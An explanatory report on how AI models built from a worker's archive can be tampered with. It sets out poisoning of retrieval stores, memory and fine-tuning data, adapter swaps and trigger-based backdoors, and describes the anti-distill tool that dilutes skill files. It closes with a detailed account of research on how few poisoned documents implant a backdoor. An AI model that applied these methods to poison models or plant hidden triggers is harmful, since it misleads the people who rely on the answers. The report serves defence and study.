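# Tampering with an AI Model Trained on a Person's Working History

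## What a model of someone's work contains and where it can be altered

A personal model is an AI system that a company or worker builds from the worker's records so that people can consult years of work by typing a question. Some vendors call it an employee digital twin. The records form an archive of emails, documents, code, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The system uses a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word fragment after another. The builder connects the archive to the language model through further training, search, stored notes or a mix of these. Tampering means deliberately altering the archive, or anything derived from it, so that the answers become vague, wrong or biased.

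Such systems are already on sale. The startup Viven, which announced $35 million in seed funding in October 2025, creates a customized language model for each employee from that person's emails, meeting notes and recordings, chat threads and internal documents, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Viven raises $35M to create digital twins* (2025). Bersin, an early customer who also promotes the product, wrote in *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025) that his twin reaches back 15 years because he keeps his old emails online. He expected one big use to be retaining people's knowledge when they leave.

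Some people build models of their own work. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reported that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. QOSHE's *Could a digital twin make you into a 'superworker'?* (2026) describes "Digital Richard", a small language model that Richard Skellett has spent three years building from his meetings, calls, documents and presentations, and consults himself.

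### One report and the places it ends up

In an invented example, a structural engineer has left behind 40,000 documents from 15 years of work. Her firm has used them to train an adapter, which is an add-on to a language model. Her colleagues talk to an assistant that uses this adapter and 3,000 memory entries. One of the documents is a report on a car park. The original drawings allow a load of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre on the upper deck, but she found corroded reinforcement and cut the limit to 1.5 until the reinforcement is repaired. Years later, a colleague asks the model what the deck can carry.

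If someone changed 1.5 to 2.5 in the archive before the firm built anything, every later copy contains the change. Once the firm starts building, the report exists in several forms, and a tamperer can alter any one of them.

The form that is hardest to inspect is the one that training produces. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case the archive. To save memory and money, a builder can leave the original weights alone and train only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adds what fine-tuning taught to the unchanged base model. *Small Is Enough* (2026), which concerns a system for rewriting text in one user's style, gives the formula for a common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA:

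$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here W is one of the base model's tables of weights. B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W, and training changes only B and A. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α scales their product. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million in W.

During training, the car park report, like the 39,999 other documents, slightly changed many of the adapter's numbers. The adapter does not store the report as text, so nobody can open the file and look up the load limit, which may not have survived training at all. *AI-native Memory* (2024) reports initial experiments suggesting that a LoRA adapter on a model with seven billion weights was enough to capture one user's memory, but this falls far short of showing that every figure in 40,000 documents comes back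 correctly. A tamperer can alter the documents before training, or swap the finished adapter for another.

*Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) shows the steps in a working email assistant. The team used sent emails from nine people, between 150 and 742 per person. A language model first rewrote each email as an instruction that might have produced it, such as a request to write to Joanne and set up a meeting on Wednesday. The team then fine-tuned a model to reproduce the original email from the instruction. Training usually took under an hour and needed only one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The generated instructions are a second set of training data, which someone could tamper with while leaving the emails intact. For everyday use, the team merged the adapter into the base weights, which leaves no separate file to remove if something is wrong with it. An owner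 who does this needs to keep the unmerged original.

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which the system fetches passages for the model to use when it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Typically, software cuts the car park report into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When a colleague asks about the deck, the software computes an embedding for the question, picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, and pastes them in above the question. The figure 1.5 is still in the store as plain text, so a tamperer can change the answer by editing the passage, deleting it, or adding a false one that matches the question better than the true one does. The change takes effect from the next question, without retraining.

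Persistent memory consists of notes that an assistant writes about a user or a task and reads again in later sessions. Microsoft's assistants store preferences such as communication style, context such as details of past projects and key contacts, and explicit instructions from the user (Microsoft, 2026). The engineer's report might shrink to one line in her 3,000 entries, with the car park's name and the limit of 1.5. That line may well omit the corrosion that was the reason for the limit, so a reader who sees 2.5 in place of 1.5 would have nothing to compare it with.

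The report can also end up in a skill file, a set of written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a task or how a particular worker does things. An agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out steps as well as write. The lesson of the car park might become a rule: where an older deck shows corroded bars, lower the permitted load and ask for a site inspection. Deleting the second half of that rule would affect every old deck the agent assesses from then on.

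Many systems combine several of these, and the copies can conflict. Panza had both a fine-tuned model and a retrieval store, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that adding retrieval to one of their fine-tuned models lowered the word-for-word overlap between its output and the emails people had actually written. They suspected that the model was copying old emails too closely. Including retrieved emails in its training reduced the problem, because the model could then learn to ignore irrelevant ones. They did not test false passages, but the result suggests that a false passage in the store could override a correct adapter, and that someone who repairs only one copy of the car park report cannot assume the answer is now right.

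### TrendAI's comparison of designs

The fullest public analysis of attacks on personal models comes from TrendAI, a security brand of the company Trend Micro, which presented it in March 2026. Its authors, Gelfand, Kropotov and colleagues, compare three designs and name a main risk for each:

| Design | How it works | Main risk, according to TrendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | A dedicated language model, trained on the employee's data | Theft of the weights, which run anywhere |
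| Retrieval-based system | A central model searches a personal store of documents and embeddings | Poisoning: false or altered content changes the answers |
| Tool orchestration | Chains of prompts with access to tools and accounts, and no lasting model of the person | Theft of the access tokens |

Gelfand and colleagues write that most twins in production use retrieval or tool orchestration. Fine-tuned twins remain relatively uncommon, though they expect more of them as models move onto local devices. Hybrids are more common. They give no counts, so this is an informed impression of the market. Descriptions of the same product can also conflict. They describe Viven's product as retrieval-based, whereas SiliconANGLE reported that it uses a customized model for each employee. A firm that wants to know where its engineer's report is stored will have to ask the vendor, because marketing descriptions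 are not a reliable guide.

The table could mislead because it lists poisoning only beside retrieval. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Gelfand and colleagues say that poisoned data directly alters a fine-tuned model's weights. They consider tool orchestration less susceptible because its behaviour depends on external tools. That seems right for training data but less so for instructions, since anyone with permission to edit the prompts and skill files can change what the agent does.

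Their threat model has three routes of attack. Hijacking means taking control of an existing twin, for instance with stolen credentials. Shadow creation means making an unauthorized copy. Poisoning corresponds to tampering, and the methods they list are breaking into source systems such as email or document repositories, injecting content into the training pipeline or the retrieval index, manipulating personnel and performance data, and fabricating meeting transcripts. A poisoned twin would behave mostly as before, but with added biases or backdoors.

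The analysis also divides what a twin holds into four layers: knowledge, personality (how the person communicates), mindset (how the person decides) and trust (who defers to the person). Robert McArdle, a co-author, told IT Brew that mindset was the most critical (*Employee digital twin attacks will be a bigger problem than credential theft*, 2026). Mindset is also largely hypothetical, since the analysis calls decision modelling "emerging" in one place and "not yet deployed" in another. It treats trust as a matter for research. The knowledge layer, where the car park report belongs, is the one companies already use.

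Gelfand and colleagues state that no compromise of an employee digital twin had been publicly documented when they wrote, and they call their work predictive threat modelling. TrendAI sells security products, and the analysis ends with several paragraphs on how the company's own products protect digital twins. Its forecasts deserve particular caution. Trend Micro's *Employee Digital Twin Attack Surfaces* (2026), a one-page summary, predicts that attackers will start targeting twins within 12 to 18 months, which means between March and September 2027, and that such attacks will surpass credential theft in severity by 2027. The argument for the second forecast is that a company can reset a password but not a stolen identity. That may be true of theft, but it does not apply to tampering, because an owner who has kept a reference version (a trusted earlier copy of the model, archive or memory,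 kept for comparison) can go back to it.

No confirmed compromise of a personal model seems to have become public between March and early October 2026, though a company that found one might well keep quiet. The closest events involve general assistants. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records that researchers at the security firm Varonis found a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that allowed, among other things, lasting changes to its memory. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations of memory poisoning so far have come from security researchers.

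### Four kinds of damage

Data poisoning is altering or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Memory poisoning is inserting a false fact or an instruction into persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. Each term describes a method that can cause different kinds of harm.

The crudest effect of tampering is a general loss of quality. Someone fills the engineer's archive with duplicates, contradictory drafts and generic text, and the model's answers about load limits become vague. Akamai's *AI Data Poisoning Attacks*, a security vendor's guide, calls this an availability attack and says its aim is to erode trust in the system. Users will notice the loss of quality fairly soon but may not suspect tampering, because a badly built personal model gives vague answers too.

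Planting a single false fact leaves the rest of the model working. If the limit for the car park is changed to 2.5, the model remains excellent on all her other projects, and nobody finds the error without asking about that car park. One way to plant a claim in the weights is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning the model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true.

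A model can have a lasting bias even if none of its individual answers is false. Suppose the altered model favours one supplier's anchors, or recommends repair whenever the choice between repair and replacement is close. An engineer could defend each recommendation, so the bias shows only when someone compares several dozen of them with those made by the person whose work the model was trained on.

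A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model might give correct limits to everyone until a question includes a certain project code, and then leave out all warnings about corrosion. Ordinary testing misses it unless a tester happens to type the code. IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* distinguishes only targeted from non-targeted attacks, which would group the false fact, the bias and the backdoor together. This report separates them because they need very different tests.

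### Who could do it, and with what access

Gelfand and colleagues sort attackers by motive into states, criminals after money, malicious insiders and industrial spies. Sorting attackers by the access they need is more useful to an owner deciding which permissions to restrict.

| Who | Access needed | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| The person modelled | Their own mail, files and notes | The archive before the model exists, and often memory entries afterwards |
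| A colleague | Write access to shared folders, or permission to talk to the model | Shared documents and transcripts, and memory if conversations feed it |
| An administrator | Control of the search index, the training job or the model files | Any of the copies, and possibly the logs |
| An outsider | A way to get text into the archive, such as an email address to write to | Passages in the retrieval store, memory entries, the next round of training data |
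| A supplier | Control of the base model, the hosting service or an update | Weights and software, for many customers at once |

Tampering is hard to identify when the person being modelled makes the changes. Nobody has easier access to the archive, and TrendAI's list of likely targets for malicious insiders includes departing employees' own twins, with revenge among the motives. But people also have good reasons to remove things. Viven lets users keep personal and family emails out of the system, and Bersin mentions that a twin may push everyone to clean up their files. If the engineer's archive has a gap for the spring of one year, the engineer could have sabotaged it or removed personal emails about a divorce.

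An outsider needs little access to tamper with such a model. IT Pro, reporting on a warning from the security firm Forcepoint, said instructions can reach an agent's memory through web pages, shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages and PDFs with hidden text. Automatic updating makes this easier. Operator Collective, an investor in Viven, advertises that new emails, meetings and documents feed into the twin without manual effort. If a contractor emails the engineer about the car park, that email also enters her model unless something checks incoming messages before they are stored.

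Replacing an adapter takes more skill and much deeper access, but not much money. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, estimate that fine-tuning a model on one person's writing takes a few hours on a graphics card that sold for around $1,200. They were worried about impersonation by strangers, but their figures imply that an administrator who can read the engineer's archive and overwrite her adapter could train a slanted replacement over a weekend.

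Running everything at home removes only some of these people. Mindverse's *Second Me* is an open-source personal model that users train and run on their own computers, so no hosting company holds the weights. But users still depend on suppliers for the base models, which come mainly from the Qwen2.5 series, and for the program itself, which they download from a public repository.

### Why a wrong answer can pass unnoticed

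If a model of someone's work gives the wrong load limit for a car park deck, the mistake is harder to catch than a general chatbot's wrong boiling point for ethanol. Millions of people could notice the ethanol mistake, and any handbook gives the correct value. Perhaps three people ever knew the deck's load limit. One has retired, one has moved to a competitor, and the third remembers only that there was some problem with the upper level. No public source gives the figure, and the colleague who asks the model does so because she doesn't know it.

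Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when they evaluated Panza. They could easily test general knowledge with standard language-model benchmarks, but they had "no database of user-specific knowledge". They therefore limited themselves to what the emails contained, set aside 20 per cent of each person's emails, and measured how closely the model's output matched them. This method is reasonable for studying writing style, but it would fail as a check against tampering, because anyone who altered the emails beforehand would have altered the test emails along with the training data.

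The habit of trusting AI output makes matters worse. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser cites a large survey in which 66 per cent of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. He adds that company logs usually record the employee's decision but not the AI's part in it. If a colleague approves a heavy vehicle for the deck on the model's advice, the records will probably show only the approval.

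An owner therefore has to set up ways to check the model in advance. One is a known-answer test, a set of questions whose correct answers someone recorded beforehand and keeps apart from the model. The engineer could write one before she leaves, but it would cover only what she thought to include. Another is provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who wrote it and what has changed it since. This record would show that the car park report changed in a year when nobody was working on the car park. A person could realistically read only part of the material. At half a minute each, the 3,000 memory entries would take one person 25 hours. At two minutes each, the 40,000 documents would take more than 1,300 hours, about eight months of full-time work, and the reader would still need to know which figures were right.

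## AI copies of departing workers in China, and a tool that removes their knowledge

In May 2026 the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reported on an engineer at the Chinese internet company Baidu whose code, documents and chats had gone into an internal AI system. He estimated that the system could replace 90 per cent of his work. The meaning of that figure depends on what he was counting. If he was counting hours, the 90 per cent may be routine changes, and the rest may be spent on failures that nobody else knows how to fix.

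A gaming media company in Shandong province kept an AI copy of an employee, with his consent, after he resigned. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that the copy answers routine questions, organizes spreadsheets, prepares presentations and sends calendar invitations. An anonymous source at the company told Hou that the copy was not as smart as the real person.

Other workers have less choice. *同事.skill走紅職場焦慮升級 人離職了，數字分身還要繼續打工？*, an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01, relays the account of Kelly, a software engineer at a large Beijing internet company. Her department requires staff to write skill files every week, and managers track how many each person produces. Layoffs help explain the fear behind resistance to such demands. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI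 could soon take over coding jobs. Two weeks later, the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues.

### How colleague.skill works

The project colleague.skill made this practice famous. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built the first version in four hours and released the project on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026. He told reporters that he did not want to replace anyone. He wanted to keep a team's unspoken understanding from being lost when someone leaves, according to 星岛头条's *内地掀「蒸馏同事」热潮 离职后仍有AI分身工作 业界料某些工种势消失* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Headline.

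The user names a colleague and supplies records. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists email archives, PDFs, screenshots, pasted text, and chats from Feishu, DingTalk, Slack and WeChat. HK01 reports that the project's instructions recommend long documents that the colleague chose to write and messages in which they made decisions. A language model then extracts the colleague's procedures, standards and rules of thumb into one file, work.md, and their way of communicating into another, persona.md. The software combines the two into a skill file that an agent reads when someone calls on it.

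People in China call this "distilling" a colleague. In AI research, distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, but colleague.skill doesn't train a model. It produces text that anyone can read, so an owner can inspect it far more easily than an adapter.

A tamperer could misuse the built-in correction feature. A user types something like "he would not say that", and the software updates the files. When a correction to the work file has the same heading as an existing section, the new text replaces that whole section, so one plausible correction could delete a page of rules. The software archives the previous version first, so the owner can roll back unless someone has used the command that clears old archives. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can encode the editor's bias. Rolling back also doesn't help if the records were already vague when the software first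 read them.

By 28 May the project had about 18,500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and its public gallery listed 215 skills. Zhou and colleagues treat these numbers only as a sign of how widely the project has spread. They do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work, and they call for studies of whether a skill catches the same problems in code as the expert it is based on.

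### The tool that removes the knowledge

Within days of colleague.skill's release, another developer published anti-distill, a free tool for workers whose employers ask them for skill files. A worker gives it a finished file and gets two back. The version for the employer looks complete but lacks the valuable parts. The other is a private backup of everything the tool removed.

Some reports name the developer as Koki Xu, while Hou interviewed an AI product manager and law graduate called Deng Xiaoxian. They are almost certainly the same person, because HK01 and 星岛头条 both describe the same tool and give the developer's screen name on the social network Xiaohongshu as "Deng Xiaoxian koki". It is unclear which name is the legal one. Relations between the two projects are better than the press coverage suggests, since Zhou and colleagues include the GitHub account that hosts anti-distill among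 the community members they thank in their paper.

The tool first has a language model label each passage of the file as safe, dilute, remove or mask, according to Agent Skills Finder's directory entry *anti-distill* (2026). The model then rewrites every passage not marked safe, keeping the headings, the order and roughly the length, so that a manager who skims the file sees nothing missing. The user chooses how much to remove. The developer, who writes as kokimemo, says in *Anti-distill Skill* that the mild setting keeps about 80 per cent of the core knowledge, the moderate one 60 and the severe one 40. She recommends the severe setting for companies that check only whether a file has arrived. She does not explain how she measured the percentages, and they are probably best read as names for the settings.

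ara.so's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer* (2026), a repackaged version of the tool, includes these examples:

| What the worker wrote | What the employer receives |
|---|---|
| Never put HTTP calls inside transactions | Transaction boundary design should be reasonable |
| Redis keys must have an expiry time; reviewers reject code without one | Caching follows team conventions |
| When problems arise, blame external factors first and never admit fault | Clarifies the full context before locating the root cause |

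The first rule concerns databases. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. When an online shop sells a lamp, for example, it might reduce its stock by one and record the order in a single transaction. Until the transaction closes, the database usually locks the changed entries, so other customers who want the lamp have to wait. An HTTP call is a request over the network to another program, such as a payment service. If the shop's code makes that call inside the transaction and the payment service takes 30 seconds to reply, those customers wait 30 seconds too. If the transaction then fails, the database cancels the order but cannot cancel the payment.

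An agent that has the original rule can search the shop's code for every network request made while a transaction is open, and reject a colleague's change that adds one. It can also rewrite the code to save the order as awaiting payment, close the transaction, call the payment service, and record the result in a second short transaction. An agent that has only the diluted sentence has nothing to search for. Two agents could interpret "reasonable" differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same code without either breaking the rule.

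This example overstates the damage, though. The advice about HTTP calls is common among programmers, and a good coding model has probably learned it from public text, so an agent might flag the mistake without the skill file. But it could not know that this team allows no exceptions. The loss is much greater when the knowledge exists nowhere else. In a longer example from ara.so's version, which may not come from the original developer, a worker explains that Wang Fang in operations keeps an undocumented calendar of days when nobody may release software. The worker also warns that one test server leaks memory and must be restarted before a load test, or the numbers will be wrong. The diluted version recommends following the team's release process and validating the test environment, so no model could work out Wang Fang's name from it.

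### Does it work?

Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tried the tool on a piece of advice for feature writers, which said to open with a character in a specific scene and let dialogue or a critical decision reveal the theme. The tool changed this to say that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants. The tool therefore did what its developer describes on at least one paragraph. None of the news reports or tool descriptions mentions a study of how much worse an agent performs with a diluted file, though one may exist. A researcher could test this without much difficulty by giving the same agent the same hundred tasks with the original file, with the diluted file and with no file. The results with no file would show how much the agent already knew.

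Yang Guangze, chief executive of the Hong Kong startup DotAI, told 星岛头条 that the tool was a gimmick, because the employer still has the worker's original documents and emails, and its IT staff can recover deleted messages. He is largely right about a personal model built from the whole archive. If the structural engineer from the car park example hands in a skill file with her knowledge removed, the firm still has her report with the 1.5 limit.

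His objection is weaker in two situations. First, much of what a worker knows never reaches an email, and companies ask for skill files partly to capture it. HK01 cites a Chinese tech blog's joke that a colleague whose chat history consists of "received", "OK" and "1" would produce a skill that only repeats those words. Second, according to Agent Skills Finder, the tool also accepts whole folders, handover documents and work guides, so a worker with write access could run it on originals in the archive. The firm could then recover the originals only if it had backups and someone noticed the changes.

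Nobody knows how common this is. The developer's project had about 1,900 stars by mid-April, but that is weak evidence of how many people submitted a diluted file. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of employees in a survey admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, but it does not mention anyone altering the records behind a personal model. The survey, by the research firm Workplace Intelligence and Writer, a company that sells AI agents, used a definition of sabotage that included entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. Some respondents also admitted to deliberately producing poor work or tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective.

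### Who owns what a worker knows

Deng's objection is about dignity as much as money. She told Hou that AI should give people more leisure, but that companies were using it to turn workers into skill files, take their jobs, and keep the copies working forever without pay. This also penalizes diligent workers, because those who write the most detailed reports are the easiest to copy.

Employers and the colleagues who stay have a case too. The missing line about the test server hurts the next engineer to run a load test, who probably had no say in the policy on skill files. In the car park example, the person hurt could be anyone standing under the upper deck.

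Chinese law does not settle the matter. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer quoted by HK01, thinks there would be little dispute over a company distilling work that an employee produced as part of the job, but that using personal emails and chat logs may violate privacy. In the same article, Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University says that knowledge gained from experience should in principle belong to the worker, and he wants contracts to specify who may use it and within what limits. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its own cover story, China's Personal Information Protection Law requires such data collection to be necessary for managing staff, and a worker would find it extremely hard to prove that a company had trained a model on their data.

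Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, distinguishes between work data, which a company may own, and the broader abilities that a person builds up over years. This seems the most useful distinction to draw, but the tool mostly doesn't follow it. An engineer can use the skill of investigating a slow database in any job, while the fact that one particular server leaks memory concerns the employer's property and is useless elsewhere. Yet ara.so lists workarounds tied to the company's own code among the things that the tool removes at every setting, so a worker who uses it withholds the knowledge to which the employer has the strongest claim.

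Payment would address part of Deng's complaint. Zhang suggests that future law may require companies to share what they earn from distilled knowledge, and Caixin Global describes a similar proposal for "data dividends". Neither would help someone who objects to having a copy at all. Consent, which the Shandong company obtained, matters more to that person, provided they can refuse without penalty.

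### When withholding becomes tampering

A worker who never writes something down may be breaking a duty to hand over her work, but she has not made the archive any less accurate. She also does not corrupt it if she removes a passage and marks the gap, because the reader knows to ask someone. Withholding becomes tampering when she replaces the passage with filler and presents the file as complete. Her employer then relies on a document that she has deliberately made less useful, and has no reason to look for what is missing.

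Deliberately removing detail can also lead to a false answer, even if nobody writes a false sentence. Suppose the engineer's skill file gave the car park's limit of 1.5 and the reason for it. At the moderate setting, the tool removes specific thresholds, so it might reduce that line to a reminder that load limits should reflect the structure's condition. An agent that has this file and the original drawings, but not her report, will find only one number for the deck, the 2.5 in the drawings.

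Sometimes the filler is untrue. In the table's third example, the rewritten file describes a colleague who blames others and never admits fault as someone who calmly establishes the context before looking for the cause. An agent that uses the file to predict how he would handle a failure will get it wrong.

An anti-distillation tool for code goes further, injecting fake features and reversing decisions at its strongest level. In a security review on ClawHub, a registry of skills for the agent program OpenClaw, the reviewer warns of misuse and advises users to consider the legal position before running the tool on code that is not solely theirs. Even if workers have a right to keep hard-won lessons to themselves, that right doesn't extend to recording the opposite of what they learned for the next person.

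Companies already treat some interference by insiders as misconduct. In October 2024, the BBC reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. ByteDance said the incident had not affected its commercial products and rejected online claims that the damage exceeded $10 million. Few employees have the access needed to disrupt training on company systems, as the intern did. A worker using anti-distill needs only the document the manager asked for, and the vague result looks so much like poor writing that it takes a known-answer test to tell them apart.

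Workers can also object to distillation openly. The *distill-protocol* entry in Tessl, another skill directory, describes a tool that attaches terms of use to a person's files, such as human readers only or no commercial distillation. Tessl's *distill-shield* describes a companion tool that plants canaries, distinctive markers that can reveal later copying, in a handover package. It is meant only for data that the user has the right to dispose of. Terms of use will not stop a determined employer, but people who later work with the files can see what limits the worker set.

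## The 250-document experiment: how much of an archive must be altered

Someone who wants to alter the engineer's adapter through her archive has to decide how many of her 40,000 documents to change. Each change takes time and raises the risk of being noticed, but too few may have no effect among the rest of the training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment on this question up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

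The experiment's models learned to react to a trigger by producing gibberish, switching language or answering requests they should have refused. It did not test personal archives or false knowledge about anyone's work. Mainly the finding about how many documents must be altered applies to the engineer's archive, and the study's fine-tuning results are a better guide than the part that made headlines.

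### Percentages before 2025

Earlier researchers usually described an attack by the share of the training data it needed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of mostly public text. Their models had between 600 million and 7 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). When 0.1 per cent of that text was poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The simplest attack, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger, persisted through that later training even when only 0.001 per cent of the text was poisoned.

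Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether a model trained on ten times as much text needs ten times as much poisoned text. Large models looked fairly safe if the required percentage stayed the same. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens to tamper with a model trained on a trillion, and few attackers could get that much text into a training set.

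Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked at model size instead. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2 per cent were harmful. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, one-sided commentary about a politician, or insecure code that appeared only when the prompt gave a certain year. In most model families, the larger models learned the bad behaviour faster. The Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, and the evidence on the insecure code was only suggestive. Every set had 5,000 examples, so 2 per cent always meant 100, and the results can't separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the count.

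### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text by holding the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. Every version had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training text. The team trained each of the 24 combinations three times to allow for chance.

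The poisoned documents linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. To test whether a model had learned the link, the team had it continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a probability of 1 per cent. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

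The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The last column below gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Parameters | Tokens read | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
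| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The shares follow from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens. For the smallest and the largest model:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

With 250 poisoned documents, the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of almost 22 from the smallest model to the largest. Yet the smallest model, with by far the highest share, showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents that difference disappeared, and the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped. If the percentage decided the outcome, an attacker would need about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the largest model's training data, the share Zhang and colleagues mostly used, would take about 155,000.

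According to Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether it was reading 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens in all, so dilution over that range made little difference. These versions differ in the amount of clean text but not in model size. That matters because larger models learn more from each example, which could hide a weakening effect of dilution if model size and the amount of clean text increased together.

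A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on even a billion clean documents about, say, tax law barely weakens the link between the trigger and the model's response to it. Training changes the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps that include poisoned examples. When they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total.

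They also found that the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents when they trained Pythia, an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, to switch from English to German. The poisoned share in those runs varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

### Fine-tuning

A firm that builds a personal model rarely does any pretraining, so its situation is closer to the fine-tuning tests that Souly and colleagues ran. Those tests used sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

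The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Some of the fine-tuning examples reinforced those refusals, while an equal number of poisoned examples trained the model to comply when a trigger followed the request. The team mixed these with varying amounts of ordinary instructions and answers. Another model judged whether the responses complied. The backdoor's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model usually still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced with a similar phrase.

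The clearest numbers come from GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service to answer in German after a trigger. They used sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. With each set, the backdoor's success rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest set and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. The team ran most settings at the largest size only once because of the cost. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The team couldn't say why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains a model.

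Souly and colleagues also searched for formulas that fit the results. For Llama they found

$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where S is the success rate, n the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.86 to the power β shrinks towards zero. Any n raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the size of the dataset drops out. The formula puts 50 per cent success at about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. These figures are rough. The matching formula for GPT-3.5-turbo puts 80 per cent success at about 37 examples in the largest set, well below the 50 to 90 that the team observed, and they warn themselves that slightly different data would have produced different equations.

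The builder's training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the team raised it sixteenfold on a set of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" when the dataset grows and the training settings stay the same, but it can change considerably when the settings change.

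The order of the training data also mattered. Poison worked best when the team spread it evenly through the data, roughly as happens when a builder shuffles an archive before training. When the team placed it at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked but 20 did not. Even 100 failed if the learning rate declined towards zero, as it does in many training runs. Poison at the start mostly failed because training on the later clean examples removed most of its effect. Yet 20 examples at the start left more of a trace than 20 at the end, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

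### Clean training afterwards

Further training on clean examples can weaken a backdoor, which could help an owner. When all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the team took versions trained with 90 or 180 poisoned examples in 10,000 and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, though not to zero.

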